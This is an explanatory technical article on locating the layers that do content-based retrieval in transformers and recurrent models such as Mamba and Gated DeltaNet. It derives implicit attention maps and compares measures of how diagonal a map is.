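# Finding the Layers That Retrieve in a Trained Sequence Model by Reading Per-Layer Attention Maps

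## Lookup and carrying forward: the two jobs of a mixing layer

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most have dozens of layers, and part of each layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Some layers retrieve a particular item from far back, such as a phone number from a thousand words earlier, while others mostly blend each position with its neighbours. To tell them apart, researchers often start with a layer's attention map, a matrix whose entry (i, j) measures how strongly position j contributes to the output at position i. Weight far from the main diagonal suggests retrieval and weight close to it suggests blending, but this test can fail because layers work together, and a lookup may depend on a layer whose own map is almost purely diagonal.

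### Inside a layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection.

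Each layer consists of a mixing layer, which combines vectors from different positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. So any information about position 3 in the vector at position 50 came through a mixing layer.

In a transformer, the standard architecture, the mixing layer uses softmax attention. It multiplies each input vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position i is a weighted sum of values:

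$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sums stop at i because each position can't use later ones. The matrix A is the attention map, whose rows each sum to 1. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and map, and adds up their outputs. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two things are completely separable, so a map shows the source of a transfer but not its content.

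Attention takes a lot of memory and compute. To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it keeps them in a cache that grows with the text. Comparing every pair of positions takes time that grows with the square of the text's length.

### Recurrent layers and their fixed-size state

A recurrent layer keeps no such cache. It compresses the past into a state $h_t$ of fixed size and updates that state at every token:

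$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The layer then computes its output from the updated state:

$$y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

$A_t$ (unrelated to the attention map A above) sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the new input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out. State space models such as Mamba and linear attention models such as Gated DeltaNet both follow this pattern, with different choices of $A_t$. Unrolling the recurrence turns $y_t$ into a weighted sum over earlier inputs, so a recurrent layer has a map too, though an implicit one.

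In Mamba-2, $A_t$ reduces to a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 for each head, which the layer computes from the current token. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) say this number controls the head's memory horizon. About 60% of what the layer wrote fifty tokens ago remains if $\alpha_t$ stays at 0.99, but only half a percent remains if it stays at 0.9. A larger step size, $\Delta_t$, makes the layer both forget faster and write the current token more strongly.

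Exact lookup is harder with a fixed-size state, partly because the state can take only a limited number of values. There are $D^L$ strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. If the state can take fewer values than that, some strings must leave the model in the same state, and it cannot reproduce them all. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a model with |S| possible states fails to copy a random string with probability above $1 - |S|/D^L$. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that the memory a model needs to recall key-value facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary.

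These bounds are looser than they sound. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The fixed-state models they trained did far worse. Transformers needed only about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that.

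Capacity can't be the whole explanation, and *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this directly. Mamba-2 models were given a name first and the phone book afterwards, so they could in principle ignore every entry but one. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting a single marker word before the right entry more than doubled one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. This is because what Mamba writes to its state depends on the current token's vector. It computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from that vector alone, so the vector must already carry the information that the token matters. With the marker, a simple classifier could read that information from the vector after a layer or two, but without it the signal kept building for nearly ten layers, by which point some of the layers with the most important state updates had passed.

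### One layer, both jobs

Content-based retrieval (also called key-value lookup) fetches information from whichever earlier position holds content that matches the current query. State propagation carries or blends information forward along the sequence without selecting an item by its content.

In the five-token prompt "Dana 7 Omar 4 Dana", the right continuation is 7. At the last position, one attention head may put its weight on "7", three places back, because it follows the earlier "Dana". Another head in the same layer may put its weight on "4" because that is the previous token. A single head can also split its weight between the two. Swapping the pairs gives "Omar 4 Dana 7 Dana", where both heads put their weight on "7", now the previous token. Their rows in the attention map are then identical, though only the first head is matching content. Distance from the diagonal is therefore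 a clue to which job a head is doing, but not when the prompt keeps the answer close to the question.

In a recurrent layer, the two jobs are harder to separate because retrieval depends on propagation. The state has to carry the pair "Dana 7" across "Omar 4" before $C_t$ can pick it out, and if the pair decays on the way, there is nothing left to match.

### Tests of lookup

Researchers measure retrieval with a few standard tasks, most of them artificial:

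| Task | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a | 2 |
| Multi-query associative recall | A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then the queries A C F E B | 4 6 1 2 3 |
| Copying | q x m b, then a marker that means "copy" | q x m b |
| Finding a sentence in a long text | many pages with one planted sentence, "The vault code is 5183", then a question about the code | 5183 |

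Associative recall has the longest history of these tasks. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested two-layer models on it with 20-token sequences. Attention scored 100%, and two state space designs of the time scored 86% and 78%, where guessing gives 25%. They traced the lower scores to the lack of two abilities, remembering the token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. Their own recurrent layer, H3, has a component for each ability and scored 99.8%.

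The multi-query form exists because the simple one was too easy. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) studied gated convolutions, which are low-compute mixing layers whose filters don't depend on the input. They solved single-query recall perfectly but still lagged behind attention on real text. Most of the gap came from tokens like the last word of "Hakuna Matata means no worries … Hakuna Matata means no worries", which a model can get right by recalling the earlier phrase. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap. Predicting real text requires many recalls at varying distances with a large vocabulary, and the multi-query task reproduces those conditions. On this task, two-layer attention models succeeded with vectors of length 64 at every sequence length tried, up to 512, while the gated convolutions needed vectors at least as long as the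 sequence.

A model can copy a string by repeating the same lookup at every step, matching the last few tokens to their earlier occurrence and outputting the token that came next. A model that always sees strings of one length could instead copy by looking back a fixed number of places, without any matching. To check for matching, Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated stretches in the strings. Copying failed once the repeats were long enough to make the match ambiguous, as expected if the transformer finds its place by content.

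The long-text test, usually called needle in a haystack, is the closest to ordinary use. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) applies it to models that mix attention and recurrence.

### The induction mechanism

In "Dana 7 Omar 4 Dana", the item to fetch is "7", but the query is about "Dana". Nothing in the embedding of "7" mentions Dana, so a query for Dana has nothing to match at that position. Transformers get around this in two steps:

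1. An earlier layer copies the identity of the previous token into each position. The vector at "7" now also holds "preceded by Dana", and the vector at "4" holds "preceded by Omar".
2. In a later layer, the final "Dana" produces a query for positions preceded by Dana. The key at "7" matches, and the head copies the value 7 into the last position, where it becomes the prediction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the head that does the matching an induction head. It defines this as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability. The rule works for any tokens, so a model can apply it to pairs it never saw in training.

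Very small trained models show the mechanism clearly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no feed-forward parts to give the label of a queried item. The subdiagonal dominates the earlier layer's weights, so each position attends mainly to the one before it. The later layer matches the query against what the earlier one fetched. The researchers proved that training can change only 19 numbers in a simplified version of the model, and they found that three of these form the whole mechanism: one for the step back, one for the match and one for the output.

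A transformer can skip the step back only if it is much larger. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that, with a single layer, the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and only the precision grows, logarithmically. Their proof splits the prompt between two people, one holding the values and the other the keys. If a one-layer model could solve the task, the first person could summarise all the values in a message whose length depends on the size of the model, and the second could work out any value on the list from that message. Such a message must be about as long as the list itself.

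The step back puts nearly all its weight one place below the diagonal, so it counts as state propagation under the definitions above, and a search for far-reaching layers would discard it. But without it, the induction head has nothing to match. "The retrieval layer" may therefore be only the last step of a circuit, a set of components that together do one job. The circuit can also involve more than two layers. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examines an eight-layer transformer in which layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous token and layer 5 does the matching.

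A single Mamba layer can also do both steps of a lookup. It has a short convolution ahead of the recurrent state, which blends each token with the few before it. The convolution can do the step back, and the state can do the match. Koren and colleagues trained a simplified Mamba block with a convolution spanning two tokens, and it recalled almost perfectly but failed completely when they left the convolution out.

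### Why the location matters

One reason to look for the layers that retrieve is to explain failures. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disabled a single attention head in a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam usually taken as a test of knowledge, dropped from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Its scores on other knowledge tests did not change. The model had lost the ability to fetch the letter of the right answer, but someone who saw only the MMLU score would have concluded that it lacked knowledge.

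Where retrieval happens also matters for efficiency. A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with some softmax-attention layers, and aims for exact lookup without computing attention in every layer. In a 12-layer test by Fu and colleagues, a model with two attention layers and H3 layers elsewhere reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 19.6, against 20.6 for a pure transformer and 21.0 for H3 alone. Large hybrids now use Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers, and engineers also make hybrids by converting trained transformers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats choosing which layers keep full attention as the central question in such a conversion. Trying every option is impractical, since a 32-layer model with room for eight attention layers allows about 10.5 million combinations. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*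 (2026) instead finds the attention heads that retrieve and keeps only those, with accuracy comparable to earlier hybrids and far fewer attention heads.

Finally, knowing where retrieval happens helps researchers choose which layers to study, including those that don't fetch anything themselves. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines what the linear-attention layers of a hybrid contribute to a lookup that its softmax layers complete, because this determines which of the linear-attention layers an engineer can remove or redesign without breaking retrieval.

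## How to compute an attention map for a layer without attention

A recurrent layer never compares two positions directly, but each update is linear in the state. The layer's internal values, recorded on a prompt, are therefore enough to calculate exactly how much of each earlier input reaches a given output. These amounts, arranged in a matrix, form the implicit attention map. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derived it for Mamba, and the same method works for the other recurrent layers in current hybrids.

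### Unrolling the recurrence

Take a single channel of a Mamba layer, meaning one coordinate of its input vectors, so that each $x_t$ is just a number. The state $h_t$ is a list of N numbers, and it starts empty, with $h_0 = 0$. Applying $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ three times gives

$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Every input picks up one more factor of A at each later step. The output at position i is $C_i^\top h_i$, so it is a weighted sum of the inputs up to i:

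$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} W_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad W_{ij} = C_i^\top \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j$$

From right to left in the entry, $B_j$ writes input $j$ into the state, the $A$'s carry it from position $j$ to position $i$, and $C_i$ reads it out. On the diagonal, $i = j$, so there are no $A$'s and the entry is $C_i^\top B_i$. All entries above the diagonal are zero because an output can't depend on later inputs.

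Mamba computes A, B and C from the tokens, so each prompt has its own map. Older state space models such as S4 use the same three matrices at every position. Each map entry then reduces to $C^\top A^{i-j} B$, which depends only on the distance between positions $i$ and $j$, so the map is the same for any text. Such a layer can use the token ten positions back, but it can't search for a particular name. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) prove in the later edition of their paper that this difference separates S4 and its close relatives from Mamba.

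Computing the map takes one forward pass, during which the researcher saves A, B and C at every position. In Mamba each decay has the form $\exp(-a\Delta_k)$, where a is a learned positive rate and $\Delta_k$ is the step size at token k. The product of the decays between j and i is therefore $\exp(-a(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_i))$, so every product can be computed from one running sum of step sizes. Subtracting two values of this sum is better than dividing running products, because at a decay of 0.9 per token the running product drops below the smallest number that double precision can hold after about 7,000 tokens.

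Mamba also adds a learned multiple of the current input to the output, bypassing the state. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes this term in the diagonal entries. Ali and colleagues' formula leaves it out, so the same layer can look more or less diagonal depending on the formula.

### Content factor and decay mask

In Mamba-2 the transition $A_k$ is a single number $\alpha_k$ for each head, so it can move out of the middle of the formula:

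$$W_{ij} = \underbrace{\left(C_i^\top B_j\right)}_{\text{content factor}} \times \underbrace{\left(\alpha_{j+1}\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_i\right)}_{\text{decay mask}}$$

The content factor is a dot product between a vector computed at i and a vector computed at j, like the query-key product in attention. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) identifies $C_i$ with the query and $B_j$, which already includes the step size, with the key. Mamba-2 then multiplies this product by the decay, whereas softmax attention would divide by a total so that the row sums to 1. For a whole head, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) writes the output as $(QK^\top \odot \Gamma)V$, where $\Gamma$ is the decay mask and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

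The content factor can be large at any distance, but the mask only shrinks with distance, whether or not the content matches. A large entry far from the diagonal therefore needs both a match and a slow decay. A purely diagonal map may mean that either one is missing, so it helps to plot the two factors separately.

Distance in the mask is a sum of step sizes, not a count of tokens. A token with a step size near zero barely changes the state, so its column in the map is nearly blank and older entries remain almost intact. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this to extend a trained model's memory. In channels with a long reach, it sets the decay to exactly 1 and the write to 0 for every token whose step size falls below a threshold.

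When every $\alpha_k$ is close to 1, the mask is close to 1 everywhere on and below the diagonal, and $W_{ij} \approx C_i^\top B_j$. This is causal linear attention, which compares queries with keys as softmax attention does but skips the exponential and the division. To keep 99% of an entry for 1,000 tokens, the decay has to be about 0.99999 per token. Small step sizes would achieve that, but they would also shrink the writes. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) initializes Mamba layers near this limit by pushing the rate a towards zero and, in Mamba-1, also setting the step size to about 1.

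Mamba-1 doesn't split so neatly. Each of the N numbers in a channel's state has its own rate, and the entry is a sum over them:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k[m]\right)B_j[m]$$

This is a sum of N small maps, each with its own mask. Rochau (2026) states the general rule in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that a transition that is one shared number gives one common mask, while a general diagonal transition may need a mask for each coordinate. Mamba-3 adds rotations to the state, so the factor between j and i can change sign as well as shrink. For Mamba-1, Trockman and colleagues average the masks over all coordinates and channels to estimate how far back in the sequence a layer can use information.

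### A worked example

Consider the five tokens A 6 B 3 A, where the right continuation is 6. Suppose that each position stores its own token under the previous token as key, that each position uses its own token as the query, and that different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The decay is a constant a per token. The last row of the map then works out as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
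|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token stored | A | 6 | B | 3 | A |
| Key | none | A | 6 | B | 3 |
| Match with the final query, A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay mask for a = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weight for a = 0.9 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay mask for a = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight for a = 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only weight is $a^3$ on position 2, which holds the answer. The other four rows are empty. At position 3, for example, the query is B, and no earlier position has stored anything under B.

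Real keys are never perfectly perpendicular, so the decay can change which position gets the largest weight. Suppose the query A also matches the key B at position 4 with a strength of 0.3. With a = 0.9, that accidental match gets a weight of 0.27, well below the 0.729 at position 2, the correct position. With a = 0.5, it gets 0.15, which is more than the 0.125 at position 2. The content factor is still largest at position 2 in both cases.

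### One map per channel or one per head

A Mamba-1 layer has a separate map for each of its D channels. Mamba-2 groups the channels into H heads, and the channels within a head share the same decay and step size, so the layer has one map per head, as a transformer layer does.

Ali and colleagues say that Mamba-1 has three orders of magnitude more attention maps than a transformer. They compare two small image models, one with 384 channels per layer and one with three attention heads, a ratio of 128. Counting the N small maps inside each channel separately raises the ratio to about 2,000 when N = 16, a common choice. But the layer always adds those small maps together before they reach the output, so for most purposes the ratio is closer to 100.

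That is still far too many maps to look at. In Pitorro and Treviso's example, a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers and vectors of length 1,024 produces at least 49,000 maps for one prompt. At 2,000 tokens, those maps would hold about a hundred billion non-zero entries. Ali and colleagues list the computing resources this requires as a main limitation of their method. Someone who only wants to know where the answer came from can avoid most of this computation by computing only the last row of each map.

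The usual shortcut is to average over channels. Trockman and colleagues do this throughout and call the result the layer's attention map. They argue that the maps vary relatively little from channel to channel because B and C dominate them. Ali and colleagues' algebra partly supports this, since all channels of a layer share the projections for B and C and differ only in their rates and step sizes.

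However, rates and step sizes determine how far back a channel reaches. Ye and colleagues plotted maps for individual channels in the twelfth layer of Mamba-130M, on 2,000 tokens of its training data. In some channels, every weight above 0.001 lay near the diagonal, while others had such weights across the whole text. The researchers describe most channels as local and attribute the model's long-context ability mainly to the global minority. This contradicts the claim of little variation, at least for reach, because channels that match the same content can still retain it for very different lengths of time.

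Averaging over channels can hide a minority that decay slowly. If 90 of 100 channels with the same content factor have a decay of 0.5 per token and the other ten have a decay of 0.999, the averaged weight for equally good matches is 0.55 one token back but only 0.09 a hundred tokens back, so the layer looks local. In the ten slow channels, the weight a hundred tokens back is still 0.90. Ye and colleagues sort channels by the product of their decays over the training length, which doesn't require attention maps. Averaging the two groups separately would then avoid the problem.

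A plain average also counts every channel equally, including those that the rest of the layer ignores. Pitorro and Treviso instead follow the contribution of token j through the gate and the output projection. This produces a vector whose length is one entry in a single map for the layer. They tested this on copying, where the correct source of each token is known. For Mamba-2, the share of true sources among the top-ranked positions rose from 39% with the plain implicit map to 74%. The gain was smaller for Mamba-1, from 22% to 27%, though a variant that measures contributions differently reached 36%.

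### Layers that overwrite

Mamba-2 decays everything in a head's state at the same rate, so it has trouble when a prompt assigns a new value to a key. In the prompt A 6 A 3 A, both 6 and 3 are stored under the key A. With a = 0.9, the final row of the attention map has a weight of 0.729 on the outdated 6 and 0.9 on the current 3, so the output is a blend of the two.

The delta rule deals with this by removing the old value before it writes the new one. Layers that use it include DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet, which makes up three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The state is a matrix $S_t$ that turns keys into values. At each token, the layer looks up what the state currently returns for the new key, subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of it, and adds the same fraction of the new value:

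$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top = S_{t-1}M_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad M_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

The output is $S_t q_t$. Unrolling from an empty state works as before, except that the factors are now matrices, whose order matters:

$$W_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} M_{j+2} \cdots M_i\, q_i$$

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, give this map and suggest it could be useful for interpretability. The weights are wrong without $\beta_j$, which their formula for a single entry omits but their matrix version includes.

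If a later token s reuses a key k of length 1 with $\beta_s = 1$, the old entry meets the factor

$$k^\top M_s = k^\top - (k^\top k)k^\top = 0$$

and its weight disappears. In A 6 A 3 A, with $\beta = 1$ throughout, position 3 writes under the key 6, which is perpendicular to A and leaves the entry for A alone. Position 4 writes under A again, and the weight on 6 goes from 1 to 0. The last row has a weight of 1 on the 3 and nothing else. Had $\beta_4$ been 0.5, half the weight on 6 would have survived. Keys that overlap with A make the result less clean, because they can spread part of the old entry into other directions. But a query for A at the moment of the rewrite still finds nothing older, since $M_s k = 0$ too.

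Some versions allow $\beta$ up to 2. A rewrite with $\beta_s = 1.5$ leaves the old value with a weight of −0.5, so the layer subtracts it. The negative weight looks odd in a map, but *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) links the wider range of $\beta$ to state tracking, the ability to follow a quantity through a series of changes.

Gated DeltaNet multiplies each $M_s$ by a forget gate $\alpha_s$ between 0 and 1. The gates are plain numbers, so they collect at the front:

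$$W_{ij} = \left(\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_i\right)\,\beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} \cdots M_i\, q_i$$

The gates form a decay mask like Mamba-2's, but the rest doesn't split into a match and a mask, because what survives from position j to position i depends on the keys in between. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), diagonal transitions mix only tokens, while delta-rule transitions mix both tokens and channels. Rochau shows that changing coordinates doesn't remove this difference, because the result of applying delta-rule transitions generally depends on their order, so no single set of coordinates makes them all diagonal. An old position can therefore have a small weight either because the gates faded it or because a later token replaced it, and computing the gate product separately shows which.

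DeltaNet has a second, equally exact map. Yang and colleagues rewrite the state as a sum of corrections $u_j = \beta_j(v_j - v_j^{\text{old}})$, each stored under its key, where $v_j^{\text{old}}$ is what the state returned for that key before the write. The weight on correction j is $k_j^\top q_i$, with no M's. In A 6 A 3 A, this map puts a weight of 1 on both position 2 and position 4. Position 4 holds the correction "3 minus 6", so adding the 6 from position 2 gives 3. The map over values is better for finding the source of an answer, because the map over corrections still gives weight to entries that the layer has overwritten.

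Computing the full matrix requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per prompt token, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Computing a single row i takes much less. The calculation starts with $r = q_i$ and moves backwards from j = i. At each position, it records $\beta_j(k_j^\top r)$ as the weight, then replaces r with $\alpha_j(r - \beta_j(k_j^\top r)k_j)$. The queries and keys must be the ones that enter the recurrence. In the typical DeltaNet layer that *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes, those are the queries and keys after a short convolution, the nonlinear function SiLU and rescaling to length 1.

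All these maps hold the keys, queries and gates fixed, but an earlier token can also affect a later output by changing them, for instance by causing the layer to forget something. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores tokens by passing contributions back through the keys and gates as well as the values.

### Folding in the convolution, gate and normalisation

The map so far describes only the recurrence. Before it, a Mamba layer applies its short convolution and SiLU, and afterwards it multiplies the output by a gate computed from the current token. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write each step as a matrix and multiply them together:

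$$\text{folded map} = G\,W\,Z\,T$$

T is the convolution written as a matrix, with a shifted copy of the filter in each row. Z is a diagonal matrix that stands in for SiLU. W is the implicit map described earlier, and G is a diagonal matrix of gate values. Mamba-2 normalises the result, which adds another diagonal matrix on the left. Wolf and colleagues derive similar maps for Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent designs.

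The gate scales whole rows, so a position with a gate near zero takes almost nothing from the recurrence, however sharp its row in W looks. Z scales columns. The convolution moves weight between neighbouring columns, because the recurrence's input at position 2 already contains some of position 1. In the A 6 B 3 A example with a = 0.9, if the filter takes 80% from the current token and 20% from the previous one, the 0.729 on position 2 becomes 0.583 on position 2 and 0.146 on position 1, ignoring the other factors. The folded map shows more accurately where the information came from, but less sharply where the state stored it.

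SiLU makes the map harder to compute because its output for a blend of two tokens isn't the sum of its outputs for each. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. Wolf and colleagues treat that number as fixed, so the contributions add up exactly, although the number itself depends on the tokens. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's share separately, which is approximate but had a lower error than the other approximations they tried. They also trained a Mamba without this SiLU, which makes their decomposition exact, and it performed about as well.

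The additions improved the map in tests by Wolf and colleagues, who used maps from a small vision model to pick out the object in a photograph and measured the overlap with its true outline. The recurrence alone scored 53.2 out of 100, and the full map scored 62.5. Leaving out SiLU made almost no difference. Without the gate the score was 55.8, and without the convolution it was 50.6, lower than with the recurrence alone, so the gate helped only in combination with the convolution. The gains on text were smaller. In a test of whether the highest-ranked words matter most to the answer, a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba's score rose from 0.915 to 0.934. Both results favour the full map, but neither test measured how well a map shows which layer performs a lookup, so they don't settle which version is best for that purpose.

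### Negative entries and rows that don't sum to one

Softmax makes every entry positive and every row sum to 1, so a row shows how a position divides its attention. Most implicit maps have neither property. $C_i^\top B_j$ can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts an earlier input. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, found that the standard mathematical tools for analysing attention don't apply because the weights aren't guaranteed to be positive. Mamba's maps also lack softmax's fixed scale, and its outputs have no upper limit, so Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, had to add a normalisation step to subtract one map from another, a technique that works for softmax attention. In the version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues unroll, however, the weights before the gate are positive and sum to 1.

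The delta rule can produce negative weights even when the keys and queries point in broadly similar directions. Suppose an old key is perpendicular to the query, and a newer key lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. Writing the newer key with $\beta = 1$ changes the old position's weight from 0 to −0.5.

An implicit row can also be empty, as four of the five rows in the worked example are. A softmax head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing matches, often on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *What Broke & Why* reports that 46.7% of attention goes to the first token in ordinary softmax models, compared with 4.8% in models with an added gate that can reduce a head's output. But sinks can form even where rows can be empty. Nguyen and colleagues found that Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention, also concentrates on the first token, and more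 strongly in deeper layers.

Comparing the two kinds of map requires a common scale. Ali and colleagues plotted Mamba's maps next to ordinary softmax maps after taking the absolute values of Mamba's entries and rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. This makes patterns visible but discards the sign and the overall strength. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values also discards the row's overall strength. In the worked example, the heads with a = 0.9 and a = 0.5 would both show 100% of their weight on position 2, although the first passes on almost six times as much of the answer. Any numerical summary of such maps therefore needs to include the original row totals alongside the shares.

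## Measuring how diagonal a map is

A large model produces hundreds or thousands of maps for every prompt, so researchers usually reduce each map to a single number that measures how closely it follows its diagonal. The common measures can rank the same layers differently. On a single prompt, none of them can distinguish a lookup from attention to a fixed number of positions back, so researchers need to compare prompts to separate the two.

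### Signs and empty rows

The usual formulas need rows of positive shares that add up to 1, so most implicit maps need converting first:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|}{r_i}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{k \le i} |W_{ik}|$$

*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) converts Mamba's maps this way. The absolute values have to come before the sum. *MS-SSM* (2025), which proposes a state space model with several time scales, prints a formula that sums the entries before taking the absolute value. Under that formula, entries of 1 and −0.9 would total 0.1, and their "shares" would be 10 and 9.

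Even the correct formula counts subtracting a value as reading it. In the delta-rule rewrite with β = 1.5, the old value has a weight of −0.5 and the new one 1.5, so the formula gives the old value a 25% share, although the layer is removing it. Summing the negative entries separately shows how much of a row is subtraction.

An empty row has no shares, because its total is zero. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026), which measures how diagonal a signed weight matrix is, sets empty columns to zero and puts a small minimum in the denominator. This avoids dividing by zero, but the zeros can distort an average over rows. A zero makes an empty row look far-reaching if the measure is the share of weight near the diagonal, but perfectly diagonal if the measure is mean distance. In the five-token example A 6 B 3 A, the only row with any weight has it three places back, but counting the four empty rows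 as zeros lowers the mean distance from 3 to 0.6. It is safer to leave empty rows out and report how many there were.

### Five summaries

In the formulas below, L is the length of the prompt and t is the position that holds the correct answer.

| Summary | Formula for row i | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight within a band of width w | $\sum_{j=i-w}^{i} p_{ij}$ | Reading from the last few tokens | Where the remaining weight goes |
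| Mean distance | $D_i = \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\,(i-j)$ | Typical reach in tokens | Whether any weight lies at that distance |
| Normalised distance | $D_i / L$ | Reach as a share of the prompt | Fixed habits, which seem to shrink as prompts grow |
| Row entropy | $-\sum_{j \le i} p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$ | Focus or spread | Where the focus lies |
| Target mass | $p_{it}$ | Weight on the answer | Why the weight is there |

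The first four are usually averaged over rows, while target mass uses only the row that asks the question.

**Band weight** is the most direct measure of diagonal concentration, but it depends on the width w. A width of zero counts only the main diagonal, which can be nearly irrelevant. *SparseBERT* (2021) found that in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, the main diagonal was the least important part of the map and the neighbouring positions were the most important. The paper's explanation is that the residual stream already carries each position's own content past the attention layer.

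The width should also be a number of tokens. *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation* (2022) examines a measure by Shim and colleagues that sets the width as a proportion of the sequence and then averages over all widths. Raising that proportion by 0.1 widens the window by 2 positions in an 11-token sentence and by 20 in a 101-token one, so the paper switches to steps of one token. Averaging over all widths also loses the main advantage of a band, because the result equals 1 − (mean distance)/(L − 1) and so contains no more information than the mean distance.

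A head that always attends three positions back does no content matching, yet none of its weight falls in a band of width 2. To find such heads, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) averages the weight along a line parallel to the diagonal, at a fixed offset Δ, and calls a head slash-dominant if the average exceeds a threshold. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which nearly every row must put nearly all its weight at that offset. An average of 0.5 could come from half the weight in every row or all the weight in half the rows. The stricter definition distinguishes these cases by counting rows.

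**Mean distance** doesn't require choosing a band width, but because it is an average, it can land on a distance that has no weight. A row with half its weight on its own token and half on the token 100 places back has a mean distance of 50, and so does a row with all its weight on the token 50 places back. Their band weights are 50% and 0%, so it helps to report both measures. Dividing mean distance by prompt length makes prompts of different sizes comparable, but attention that always falls ten tokens back then scores 0.1 in a 100-token prompt and 0.01 in a 1,000-token prompt.

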